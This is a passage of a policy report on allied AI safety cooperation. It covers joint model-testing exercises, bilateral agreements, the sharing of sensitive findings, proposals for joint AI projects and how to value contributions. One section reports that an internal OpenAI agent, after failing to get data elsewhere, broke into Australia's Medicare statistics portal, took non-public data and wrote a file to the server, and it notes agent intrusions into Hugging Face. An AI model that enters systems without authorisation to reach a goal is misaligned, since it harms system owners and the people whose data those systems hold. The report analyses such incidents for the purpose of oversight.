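| July 2025 | The same nine, without the United States | Whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks |

The first exercise was a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download. The three institutes found that small differences in method affected their results.

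In its second joint test, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) examined whether results change with the language of the test, and how well AI evaluators perform compared with human ones. The institutes translated harmful requests into each test language, put them to two models with downloadable weights, and had both people and another AI model judge the answers. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* lists the languages as Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The safeguards held better in some languages than in others, and the human and AI judges sometimes disagreed.

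Singapore brought together linguists and technical experts from across the network. Australia drew on researchers at Data61, part of its national science agency, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). That document's list of participants does not include the United States, although *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* mentions a US absence only from the third exercise. That exercise, held in February, also covered cybersecurity, which may explain the difference.

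In the third exercise, the participants wanted to align their methods for testing agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. But only three of the nine ran the cybersecurity tests. One was the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Cybersecurity tests on agents need specialised staff and a secure place to run them, so a member can belong to the network for years without learning to run one.

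These exercises are good evidence that institutes can agree on methods, but much weaker evidence that the network can warn its members about a new danger. The first two used models that were already public, so no institute had to decide whether to share a secret.

### Separate agreements with Britain

The United States and the United Kingdom agreed to cooperate more closely in April 2024, seven months before the network began. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes a memorandum to develop tests together, share information and exchange staff. ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reports that the institutes planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

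Late in 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them. The memorandum alone was not enough for this, since neither government owned the models. The American institute had signed agreements with both companies in August 2024, and the companies also let the British institute take part. Two governments that want to test unreleased models together therefore need to include the developer in the arrangement.

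Britain has since made similar agreements with other countries. It signed a memorandum with Australia in May 2026 and renewed its partnership with Canada on 13 October 2026. It also has an agreement with Germany, as Government Technology reported in *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*. Germany takes part in the network only through the EU.

Norway, which is not a member of the network, followed on 12 November 2026. Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) describes plans to explore joint work on model safety testing. The UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more cautious. In it, the ministers commit to "explore" sharing best practices on testing and exchanging knowledge of what advanced systems can do, but they do not mention testing a model together. The statement creates no rights or obligations,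 and any cooperation depends on available resources. The two governments aim to follow it with a memorandum, which could be more specific.

The ministers will also explore secure commercial hosting of "national compute assets and public workloads". For example, Britain could pay to run public services on chips in a Norwegian data centre. EuroHPC's rules prevent Norway from hosting a European supercomputer, so a separate deal with Britain may be a better use of Norway's cheap electricity. The statement does not connect the hosting to the testing, so Norway would not earn access to British test results by providing a site.

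| | Network, 2024 | US–UK, 2024 | UK–Canada, 2026 | UK–Norway, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests | Possible | At least one planned, on a public model | To be explored | Not mentioned |
| Sharing of findings | "As appropriate" | Planned | Regular exchanges, with a channel for sensitive reports | To be explored |
| Staff exchanges | Not mentioned | To be explored | To be explored | Not mentioned |

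On paper, the network permits nearly everything the separate agreements do. Its mission statement does not stop ten institutes from testing an unreleased model together, for example. But two institutes can more easily convince a developer that they will protect its model, and their governments may already have a secure way to exchange secrets.

The agreements described here cover six of the 15 possible pairs among the six countries. Britain is party to five of them, so the pattern resembles a hub-and-spoke arrangement with Britain at the centre. The sixth is a memorandum between the Australian government and Canada on exchanging methods, tools and evaluations.

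### Recognising another country's tests

If ten governments each wanted to test a model before release, the developer would have to support ten sets of tests. If the governments recognised one another's results instead, the developer would save time, and allies without a strong institute would gain information they could not produce themselves.

The accepting government would first need to know how the test was done. If a model succeeds at a certain cyberattack in one attempt out of five, an institute that allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of 20 per cent. One that allows ten independent attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will report about 89 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a minister who compared them might think the second institute had tested a far more dangerous model. The network's guidance on comparable settings and scoring addresses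 this problem, so it is useful preparation for recognition.

Britain and Canada have gone further. The UK government's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of appropriate security practices. They have not agreed that a test in one country will count in the other.

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 would make foreign evaluation results easier to use. According to the text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Nine governments signed, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, as did companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States and Australia are not listed as signatories. *AI firms sign Macron’s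 Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The complaint is fair, since the text sets no penalty for a signatory that publishes nothing.

Full recognition also makes it more likely that a flaw will be missed. If an institute has a 30 per cent chance of missing a particular flaw, two institutes working independently have only a 9 per cent chance of both missing it. Allies that all rely on one institute's test still face the 30 per cent risk. They could accept one another's routine results but repeat the tests for the most dangerous abilities. Some local testing would also remain necessary, because a test in English cannot show whether a model's safeguards work in Kiswahili.

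### Originator control and company agreements

The most valuable test findings are often too sensitive to publish. A report on how a model helped to design a cyberattack could teach readers to design one. In a paper for the Seoul meeting, the Canadian institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and method but using "selective disclosure" for dangerous datasets and techniques for bypassing safeguards. Governments then need a way to share with each other what they withhold from the public.

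Intelligence agencies share information under originator control, a rule that recipients may pass it on only with the source's consent. If Britain gives Canada a report under this rule, Canada cannot send it to Japan without Britain's consent. The rule makes the first exchange easier, because Britain knows where its report will go, but it slows wider sharing.

A joint report is even harder to pass on, because each source may have a veto. If each source has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to a request, and they decide independently, a report with three sources has a 73 per cent chance of clearance, and one with ten sources has a 35 per cent chance. Each source also has to trust every recipient to keep the report secret, so adding one member with weak security can make the others share less. Small groups have fewer vetoes and fewer places where a report can leak.

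Britain and Canada plan to share sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels". Only four of the network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The other six, including Japan and South Korea, would need permission to learn what those reports contain. Japan and South Korea are essential to the chip supply chain, but that does not entitle them to access.

Agreements with companies can also prevent governments from sharing information. A developer that gives the American or British institute access to an unreleased model will want to protect its trade secrets, launch plans and any unfixed weaknesses, and it can make confidentiality a condition of access. The institute may then be unable to tell other allies what it found, even if its own government would like to. The memoranda between governments do not override such a condition, because the company has not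 signed them.

The Paris Declaration does not solve this problem. Under it, developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could sign without loosening its current confidentiality terms.

Allies could deal with the veto before testing starts by having the access agreement name the institutes that may receive the results and distinguish a short conclusion from the full report. The conclusion might be that a particular version of a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, but it would not explain how. Foreign ministries and cyber agencies could act on that warning, although they would have to trust the institute that issued it. The agreement could also let the institute warn allies without the developer's consent if it found an immediate danger. Developers might resist that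 term, but an American or British institute is more likely to obtain it than a country to which the developer has given no access.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Nobody had a clear duty to tell the Australian government, and this was a bigger obstacle to information sharing than confidentiality.

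OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, recounts that the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and then turned to the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia). There it obtained non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

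| Australian date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
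| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute are told | 92 |

OpenAI's 29-day wait after recording the breach drew the most criticism. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately.

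The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an address for security tips from the public, and Services Australia took nine days to tell the AI Safety Institute. Officials had concentrated on confirming and repairing the weakness. On 19 September, a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had contacted the institute, and the agency's security chief said nobody had.

Australia had signed its memorandum with Britain less than four weeks before the breach. The Australian government (2026) lists the memorandum's aims as sharing information on capabilities and risks, conducting joint research, and supporting the network. They do not include notifying each other of incidents. Britain also had no evident role in the breach, and the American government had the most power to demand an early report from OpenAI.

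### What a notification agreement would have required

An agreement between Washington and Canberra would have bound the two governments but not OpenAI, so it would have worked only if the United States also required its companies to report such incidents. Suppose American law gave a developer 72 hours to report a breach of a foreign system, and the agreement gave Washington another 24 hours to tell Canberra. If the 72 hours had started on 12 August, Canberra would have known by 16 August, 25 days before OpenAI's email.

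Australia could also impose a duty on companies directly, and it is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Direct reporting removes one step, but a national law is hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no local business. OpenAI wants to sell in Australia, which gives it a reason to comply. A smaller country with less to offer would probably need help from the developer's home government.

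The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach "low" in impact. The Paris Declaration refers to sharing timely information on "serious" cyber and AI control incidents, so a government could have decided that this breach did not qualify. The mechanism that the United States has proposed to China is for incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). A breach of a statistics portal might not meet that test either. A better rule for allies would require developers to report whenever their agents enter a foreign system without permission, however small the damage.

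A broad trigger would produce many reports. OpenAI alone has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents. The first notice could therefore be short, giving the time, the system affected and a contact at the company, with a fuller account to follow. Each government would need a 24-hour contact point that sends the notice to its AI institute the same day. Australia could have avoided most of its own nine-day delay this way.

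Other allies may have the same weakness in their own portals, so they would want to know about the breach, but the victim may prefer to keep it quiet. The security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publicise the breach without mutual consent. Under the allies' agreement, other members could receive a description of the technique that doesn't name the victim.

OpenAI recorded the breach after 54 days, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay. The company began reviewing past runs after its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, an American technology firm, and found the breach in that review. To find such incidents sooner, allies would have to ask developers to monitor their agents during training and testing, which is more demanding than reporting.

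Governments have so far taken only preliminary steps. In September, Norway and Finland called for joint reporting mechanisms and an international institution, which the Norwegian prime minister compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Two months later, the Paris signatories recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Medicare case suggests that such a mechanism would help, and that allies could start with a contact list and a deadline before they agree on a new institution.

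### What a small institute can contribute

Kenya, Singapore and Norway cannot match the British institute's budget or its relations with developers, so they have to offer something else if they want equal access to its findings.

The case for joint testing is strongest for languages. A harmful request that a model refuses in English may succeed in another language, which anyone can use with translation software. Everyone's protection therefore depends partly on the language in which safeguards are weakest, so a Kenyan test in Kiswahili also helps protect people in London. A local team is better placed than translators hired by the British institute to notice that a translation has lost its meaning or that an answer would be harmful in the team's own country.

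Specialist work can earn a small country a larger role. Singapore, a city-state, helped to lead the first two exercises, and its institute wrote the network's paper on testing whole AI systems instead of models alone. An institute that designs a test understands the results much better than one that only translates prompts, and it can influence what the others look for. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* draws a similar distinction and records separately who designed each exercise and who ran the models.

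Lending staff may be the most practical way to contribute to another country's tests on unreleased models. A Norwegian expert on secondment to London could work on the British institute's equipment, under its security rules and any terms the developer sets, so the model would not have to leave the building. Britain would gain a skilled worker and Norway would gain experience. The expert might not be allowed to report the findings to the Norwegian government, so the secondment agreement should settle this before the expert starts.

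None of these contributions clearly justifies equal access to everything. Language tests do not reduce the risk from a leaked report on cyberattacks, and a developer may refuse to share results with another country however much it has contributed. The case for sharing urgent warnings with every member is stronger, because sending one to another government takes almost no effort and a country with a small institute can suffer as much from an attack as one with a large institute. Allies could give every member the warnings, give detailed results to those that helped with the test, and limit direct access to unreleased models to staff approved by the developer and the host institute. They would separately need a common unit of account to value a language test or a year of an expert's time in computing hours.

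## Proposals for allied AI projects, with and without the United States

The AI safety institutes' agreements let governments test models together, but none gives an ally a share in building one. Some researchers want the United States to lead its allies in building a frontier model, or the data centres it needs. Others want middle powers to build a frontier model without American leadership. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that superhuman AI would cause human extinction, wants the United States and China to stop its development and enforce the ban worldwide.

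### An American project with allied partners

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, democratic allies such as the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands, and leading companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and OpenAI. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build one very large cluster and train a frontier model on it. If this pilot succeeded, they would repeat it with each new generation of chips. Private developers would gradually join, because the project would get the best chips first.

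Allies would share the cost, which Belfield expects to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. They would also contribute chip factories and equipment, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But he would put the training clusters in the United States and have the American security services protect them. French or Canadian electricity could then help run the finished model but not train it.

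In return, people in every member country could use the model over the internet. If security were good enough, a licensed company or agency in each country could hold a copy of the weights and run the model locally. The project could also sell its older chips to these licensed bodies once newer ones arrived. Members would accept strict information security. The project would assess the risks before each large training run and test the model during and after it.

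The United States would make the decisions. Belfield considers unanimity, one vote per country and votes weighted by funding, but he expects the United States to reject any system that could cause gridlock or leave it outvoted. Instead of voting, allies would negotiate terms before joining, raise concerns later and withdraw if they were dissatisfied. Allies had more formal power even in Intelsat's early years, when Comsat, which represented the United States, needed some other members' votes to approve a budget.

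The right to withdraw also gives an ally less influence the more it has paid. An ally that had put $5 billion into a cluster on American soil could leave, but Belfield does not explain what it would get back. Allies would need a refund rule, or continued access to models they had helped to train, for the threat of leaving to give them much influence after they had paid.

Belfield's main model for dividing the benefits is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter jet. Its three tiers of countries reflected how much they paid, how much technology they received, whether their companies could bid for work, and how early they got the aircraft. An AI project could use similar tiers, but Belfield gives no method for placing a country that contributes engineers instead of money. He acknowledges that the F-35 became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

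He compares the allied project with a private one and a purely American one on seven criteria. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peaceful intent, avoiding rivalry and preventing misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, based partly on the idea that a government can't easily misuse a model in secret if it has to inform several others about each training run. However, partners whom Washington only has to consult could expose a dangerous decision but not stop it.

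The most obvious objection is that adding members would increase the risk of espionage. Belfield replies that the United States already shares sensitive intelligence with its closest allies and could demand equally strict security for the project. But he notes that many secure government sites admit only citizens, restrict travel and ban personal devices, which would make it harder to recruit researchers. If the project admitted only Americans, it would exclude the British and Canadian experts whom allies were supposed to contribute.

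Washington might refuse to share such a powerful technology with anyone. Belfield argues that the United States needs its allies' money and chip supply chain, and that they could threaten to build a rival project together. He calls a rival project second-best and doubts that East Asian allies would join, since they rely on American protection against China. Their likely reluctance considerably weakens the allies' bargaining position, because Taiwan and South Korea have the advanced chip factories.

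### Chips in return for safety commitments

Countries that join the project might also have to join Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. Members of the agreement would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that met certain safeguards. An International AI Agency would help write the safeguards and check compliance. A state that did not comply would lose access to new chips until it did. Belfield takes the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept international safeguards.

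The safeguards would build on domestic rules for frontier AI. Developers might have to assess the risks before a large training run, protect the weights and let independent experts test the model before release. Governments would also track their chips. The agreement would therefore provide compute in return for most of the duties that the American deals with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia leave out.

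Belfield would introduce the controls in stages. First, each advanced chip would get an identification number and be listed in a register, which could start with reports from just six companies. Random audits would follow, and whoever last held a missing chip would be responsible for it. Chips made later could prove their location by answering a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres of the computer that sent the message.

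Suspending chip deliveries would hurt a frontier developer even if it kept its existing chips, because those soon fall behind newer ones. It would matter much less to a country that only wanted to run older models. Such a country might accept safety duties in return for other benefits, such as cheap access to a finished model or a share of the profits, which Forethought's proposal would offer to non-members that respected its training limit.

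In a note on poorer countries, Belfield compares this with biodiversity agreements, under which countries provide genetic resources and receive some of the benefits. For AI, poorer countries might contribute the public data that developers use for training. Rich countries also have a selfish reason to offer a deal, since someone could misuse AI in a poor country to harm people elsewhere. Belfield leaves open how much bargaining power this would give the poorer countries.

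Critics could object that the agreement would encourage smuggling, divide the world into countries with and without access to chips, and antagonise China. Belfield replies that existing export controls already do all three, and that his scheme would at least give excluded countries a way to qualify. He also describes smuggling as relatively minor, but the gap of about $3 billion between Chinese and Malaysian trade records suggests that he was too optimistic.

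The bigger weakness is that the exchange works only if suppliers refuse to sell chips to countries that have not accepted the safeguards. The United States has already eased chip exports to the United Arab Emirates without publishing any requirement to test models. An ally would have little reason to accept costly safety rules if it could get the same chips by investing in American data centres. The agreement would therefore have to limit the side deals that the United States, its most powerful member, could make.

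Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest a similar exchange, in which members of a democratic coalition would get preferential access to chips in return for maintaining common standards, such as those for data-centre security. They would prefer that the United States negotiate these terms with allies rather than impose them alone, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

### A loose coalition for building data centres

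Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a US-led network that would include Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and probably India. It would have no treaty or joint organisation. Allies would host data centres and supply electricity, capital and minerals. They would gain investment, tax revenue and more influence over AI. On safety, members would follow common standards for transparency and incident reporting, and those with strong AI institutes would do most of the joint research on frontier risks.

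Companies would pay for most of the compute. The largest American technology firms are spending about $670 billion on it in 2026, so the researchers advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections instead of subsidising the industry. Allies could also speed up national security reviews of one another's investments.

This approach partly avoids having to value each country's contribution. Partners would not need to agree on what it was worth for a country to issue permits a year faster, because that country would benefit when companies built there. But its government would gain tax revenue, not a right to computing time. The proposal has no method for converting a permit or a power connection into GPU-hours, and no rules for admitting or expelling members. Because there is no formal membership, a government could leave by no longer cooperating.

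Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue against building all AI data centres in the United States. They say these centres will probably need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, while the whole American grid has a capacity of about 1,250 gigawatts and many communities oppose new sites. Privacy laws will also require companies to run some services in their customers' own countries. These are good reasons for American companies to build abroad, but the companies could do so without the common safety standards.

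Allies, conversely, worry that the United States will prove unreliable. The researchers call this worry understandable but consider American technology, capital and leadership indispensable. That explains why allies might accept the risk, but it doesn't reduce it. President Trump threatened to tax data centres abroad, which the coalition would need American companies to build.

Hosting compute could eventually give allies some protection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare compute to oil, and argue that a country or bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's supply could do real harm by credibly threatening to take that share offline. But the country would lose revenue while its data centres were off, and the United States could respond by withholding replacement chips. The threat would work best if several hosts made it together, which would need more organisation than a loose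 network has.

### A project without the United States

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers train frontier models together. Its 29 contributors include the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and researchers at Oxford. The paper does not name the members or choose a lead country. Governments would oversee the project, and appointed managers would run it with enough freedom to decide quickly. The project would have a few main sites, and countries could join as founders or, in a smaller role, as research partners.

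Members could contribute money, compute, data or staff, and receive access and licensing rights in proportion to their contributions. The model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose members pay in proportion to their means. But CERN's example does not show how to compare the value of chips, data and staff, and the *Blueprint* gives no method for doing so. The *Blueprint* also has no terms for leaving or for expelling a member. Its safety terms would commit members to "responsible AI development", without specific tests or limits.

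The group would start well behind the United States and China in compute. Using Epoch AI's data on known clusters, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100 equivalents in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The six countries' combined total was about 7 per cent of the American figure.

These numbers are more useful for comparison than as totals. They add up to less than a tenth of Stanford HAI's estimate for the whole world, so the data must leave out most chips. They also exclude possible members such as South Korea and the Netherlands. The project could use only part of the 79,000, because companies and universities already rely on those chips.

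Abecassis and colleagues expected most of the growth to come from five EU gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. These would have added over six times as many chips as the six G7 countries had. But the gigafactories are behind schedule, so the *Blueprint*'s case for acting quickly depends on data centres that may not open until about 2030. The project could rent compute at first, though its proponents want to rent as little as possible because a foreign provider could cut off access.

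They project the cost of a leading training run and of the cluster behind it as follows.

| Year | One training run | One cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

If six countries split the cost of the 2028 cluster equally, each would pay about $3.4 billion, which is affordable for a G7 government. But staying at the frontier takes many experiments and a new cluster every year or two. The projections are extrapolated from past trends, and the contributors warn that this method has significant limitations. Belfield's estimate is much higher, at hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. If he is right, each of the six might have to pay more than $30 billion.

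Middle powers could avoid most of this expense by using models whose weights anyone can download. Abecassis and colleagues accept that this may be enough for many businesses, since some open models trail the best closed ones by only about three months on certain abilities. But licences can forbid military use, and governments may stop companies from releasing weights once the models become dangerous enough. The second objection is stronger, because a country would then be limited to the models already released.

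The contributors answer doubts about scale by citing DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. They also argue that a project that fell short would still leave its members with skilled staff, useful data and better infrastructure. That is true, but those benefits support a smaller project, because the contributors also say that members must reach the frontier to escape dependence on others.

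The coalition could also break apart if Washington offered one member a better deal. A country with important chip-making equipment might leave in return for guaranteed American chips, and the remaining five members would then each have to pay $4.1 billion for the 2028 cluster instead of $3.4 billion. Strong ties with Washington discouraged wider cooperation in the Asian alliances that Izumikawa studied. Members could discourage departures by requiring any country that leaves to give long notice and pay what it had promised.

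The United States would still have influence over a project that excluded it, because the project would need American-designed chips. Members would at least keep the chips already in their own data centres if Washington stopped further sales, whereas members of Belfield's project could lose access to the whole cluster.

Some middle powers are already working in pairs. The *Blueprint* cites work by the French supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol on training a model across sites in different countries while each keeps its own data. It treats this as proof that countries can pool compute without giving up control of it. But training across sites is slower. In an experiment Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. France and the Emirates are planning a data-centre venture worth more than $30 billion, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.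 That is a much larger commitment, but it gives no other middle power a share.

### Starting with two countries and widening later

MIRI proposes restricting AI rather than building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a draft treaty that every country could join. Two rivals, the United States and China, would lead it, but allies could also agree terms between two countries first and invite others later.

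Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would start at a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, and training some of the models that anyone could download in 2025 had already taken more than 10²⁴ operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored data centre. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and about four years to reach the ban threshold.

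Members would also restrict research on more efficient training, because the compute needed to reach a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After three years at that pace, a developer could reach the same ability with one twenty-seventh of the compute, and the limits would no longer work.

Each member would contribute information, access for inspectors and control over its own chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. The main benefit would be confidence that nobody else was building superhuman AI. Members would also keep access to advanced chips, which they would deny to countries outside the treaty.

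A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to disable its large clusters or hand them over. A member accused of a breach by another would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's council could then demand more monitoring, make the accused member give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre, including one in a country that had left or never joined. Expelling a member would achieve little, since the ban has to apply everywhere.

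Scher and colleagues also describe how governments might reach such a treaty in stages, though they call this a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services. The two countries would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, covering each system's capabilities, hardware and data centre locations. They would not have to disclose weights or algorithms.

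The United States and China would also announce very large training runs in advance. Other countries could start reporting in the same format. Once the two governments had tested ways to check how chips were being used, they would negotiate the limits and turn them into a wider treaty.

Starting with reports from only the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI compute. Two governments can also correct a badly designed form or inspection method more easily than 25 can, and later members would not have to invent their own. Allies could also start with two countries for incident reports. For example, Britain and Canada could test a format before offering it to Japan and Australia.

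But a format that suits the first two countries may not suit the rest. Suppose the first two report only data centres with more than 100,000 chips. A middle power with ten sites of 20,000 chips would have 200,000 in total and report none of them. Its neighbours might want a lower threshold, but the first two might not want to disclose their own smaller sites.

The draft treaty would also make the founders' advantage hard to remove. The United States and China would be the council's only initial members, and the council could change the treaty only if both agreed. Other treaty members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council could ignore them. The council could admit new members, but each would also get a veto, so the founders would have little reason to invite anyone.

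Scher and colleagues argue that this structure reflects who has power over AI, and that a small council can adapt the rules quickly. That makes sense in an emergency but is less convincing for Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, because the treaty would depend on their factories and equipment to control the chip supply. Before joining, they could ask for seats on the council or for a fixed date to renegotiate, as the Europeans did with Intelsat.

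Allies that start with a bilateral agreement could write similar protection into it. They could set terms for new members and require a review of the format and voting rules once, say, five countries have joined. The space station's first treaty had no terms for new members, which was one reason Russia's admission was slow.

The main objection to MIRI's treaty is that neither leading power wants to stop. MIRI agrees that the political will does not exist, but believes that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that less demanding early steps could prepare the way. These steps are easier to defend than the full treaty, because a government can benefit from advance notice of a rival's training runs without believing that AI could cause human extinction. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have discussed is a small example of such a step.

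Critics also fear that governments would use such close monitoring of chips and researchers to gain more control over citizens. Scher and colleagues reply that superhuman AI controlled by a few people would threaten freedom more, and they propose narrow powers and public oversight. Their reply depends on such AI being possible and coming soon, but the monitoring would begin immediately.

### Cost, speed, dependence and enforcement

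| Proposal | Cost to governments | Speed | Exposure to one government | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's allied project | Very high, shared with companies | Starts with the next generation of chips | The United States decides and hosts the clusters | Loss of access to models or new chips |
| Carnegie's loose coalition | Low | Each country can start with its own permits | Mainly American policy on chips and investment | None specified |
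| Middle-power project | High | Limited by the lack of large data centres | The United States can withhold new chips | None specified |
| MIRI's treaty | Inspections and lost economic benefits | Needs American and Chinese consent | Either founder can block changes | Sanctions, then force |

The loose coalition is the quickest and cheapest option for governments because it requires the least of them. Faster permits would help even if no other country cooperated. But if a member failed to report an incident, its partners would have no agreed response, a problem that Pax Silica's members also have.

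The two joint projects would give allies more, but they would cost more and carry different risks. The United States could get Belfield's project running sooner because American companies already have the chips, sites and experience, but it could also change the terms after the allies had paid. The middle-power project would spread decisions among several governments, but it would start with so little compute that it might take years to catch up. A government that wanted a usable frontier model soon would probably prefer Belfield's project, while one that feared losing access would have reason to pay for the middle-power project.

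Enforcement is more credible when members have something to lose, but penalties can also deter countries from joining. MIRI's proposed treaty has the strongest penalties, and few governments would readily accept a text that allows others to bomb their data centres. Withholding chips is a milder penalty that suppliers can apply and reverse. But it would do little to restrain the United States unless the allies that make essential equipment agreed in advance to act together.

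None of the three proposals for building AI jointly includes a method for valuing contributions in kind. Suppose two countries together put $960 million into a project, a third lends 200 researchers for a year, and access is divided in proportion to contributions. If the members value each researcher at a public salary of $200,000, the third country has contributed $40 million and gets 4 per cent of the access. If they use what a commercial laboratory might have to pay, say $2 million each, its share is 29 per cent.

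## How contributions in kind could be valued and settled

Members of a joint project can avoid arguing over each delivery if they agree on its value before work starts. The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction, do this for magnets, pumps and other components. The European Union bears 45.46 per cent of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States bear 9.09 per cent each, according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025). Allies who shared compute would have to value staff and chip time as well as equipment, but they could use much of the same method.

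### ITER's fixed credits

A component can cost far more to build in one country than in another, and exchange rates move during decades of construction. ITER's members therefore agree on a value for each component in the ITER Unit of Account (IUA), equal to $1,000 in January 1989. The country that supplies the component receives that much credit, whatever it spends. The ITER Organization, the joint body that assembles the reactor, converts the unit into euros using a consumer price index. One IUA rose from €1,975 in 2023 to €2,082 in 2024.

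*Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (Minihane, 2012) sets out how a member earns the credit. The United States agreed to design and supply measuring equipment and the structure that holds it for 4,455 IUA, or about €9.3 million at the 2024 rate. A schedule divides the credit among milestones. When the American project office reaches one, it sends the evidence to the ITER Organization, which has 45 days to reply. If it doesn't reply in that time, that counts as approval. If the ITER Organization refuses, it must give reasons, and the Americans have 30 days to submit a recovery plan.

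This rule protects the supplier from waiting years for its first credit and the project from giving credit for a promise. Allies who used it would not credit a partner for chips the partner had only licensed or announced.

| Member | Share of construction cost | Share of credit for deliveries in kind, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 45.46% | 36.35% |
| Japan | 9.09% | 19.79% |
| China | 9.09% | 10.52% |
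| India | 9.09% | 10.23% |
| South Korea | 9.09% | 9.64% |
| Russia | 9.09% | 7.36% |
| United States | 9.09% | 6.11% |

Japan had earned more than three times as much credit as the United States, although the two countries have the same share of the cost. Timing probably explains much of the difference, because a country that has finished its biggest components has already collected most of its credit.

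ITER's members still have to pay cash, even with fixed credits for contributions in kind. The ITER Organization says nine-tenths of contributions arrive as components, systems or buildings, but its accounts to the end of 2024 record €5.35 billion in cash (ITER Organization (2025)) and deliveries worth 1.81 million IUA, or €3.76 billion at that year's rate. The gap will narrow somewhat as members finish their hardware. Meanwhile, the project needs cash to pay the staff who assemble the machine, and a compute pool would similarly need it for technicians and network links.

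### Who pays when costs rise

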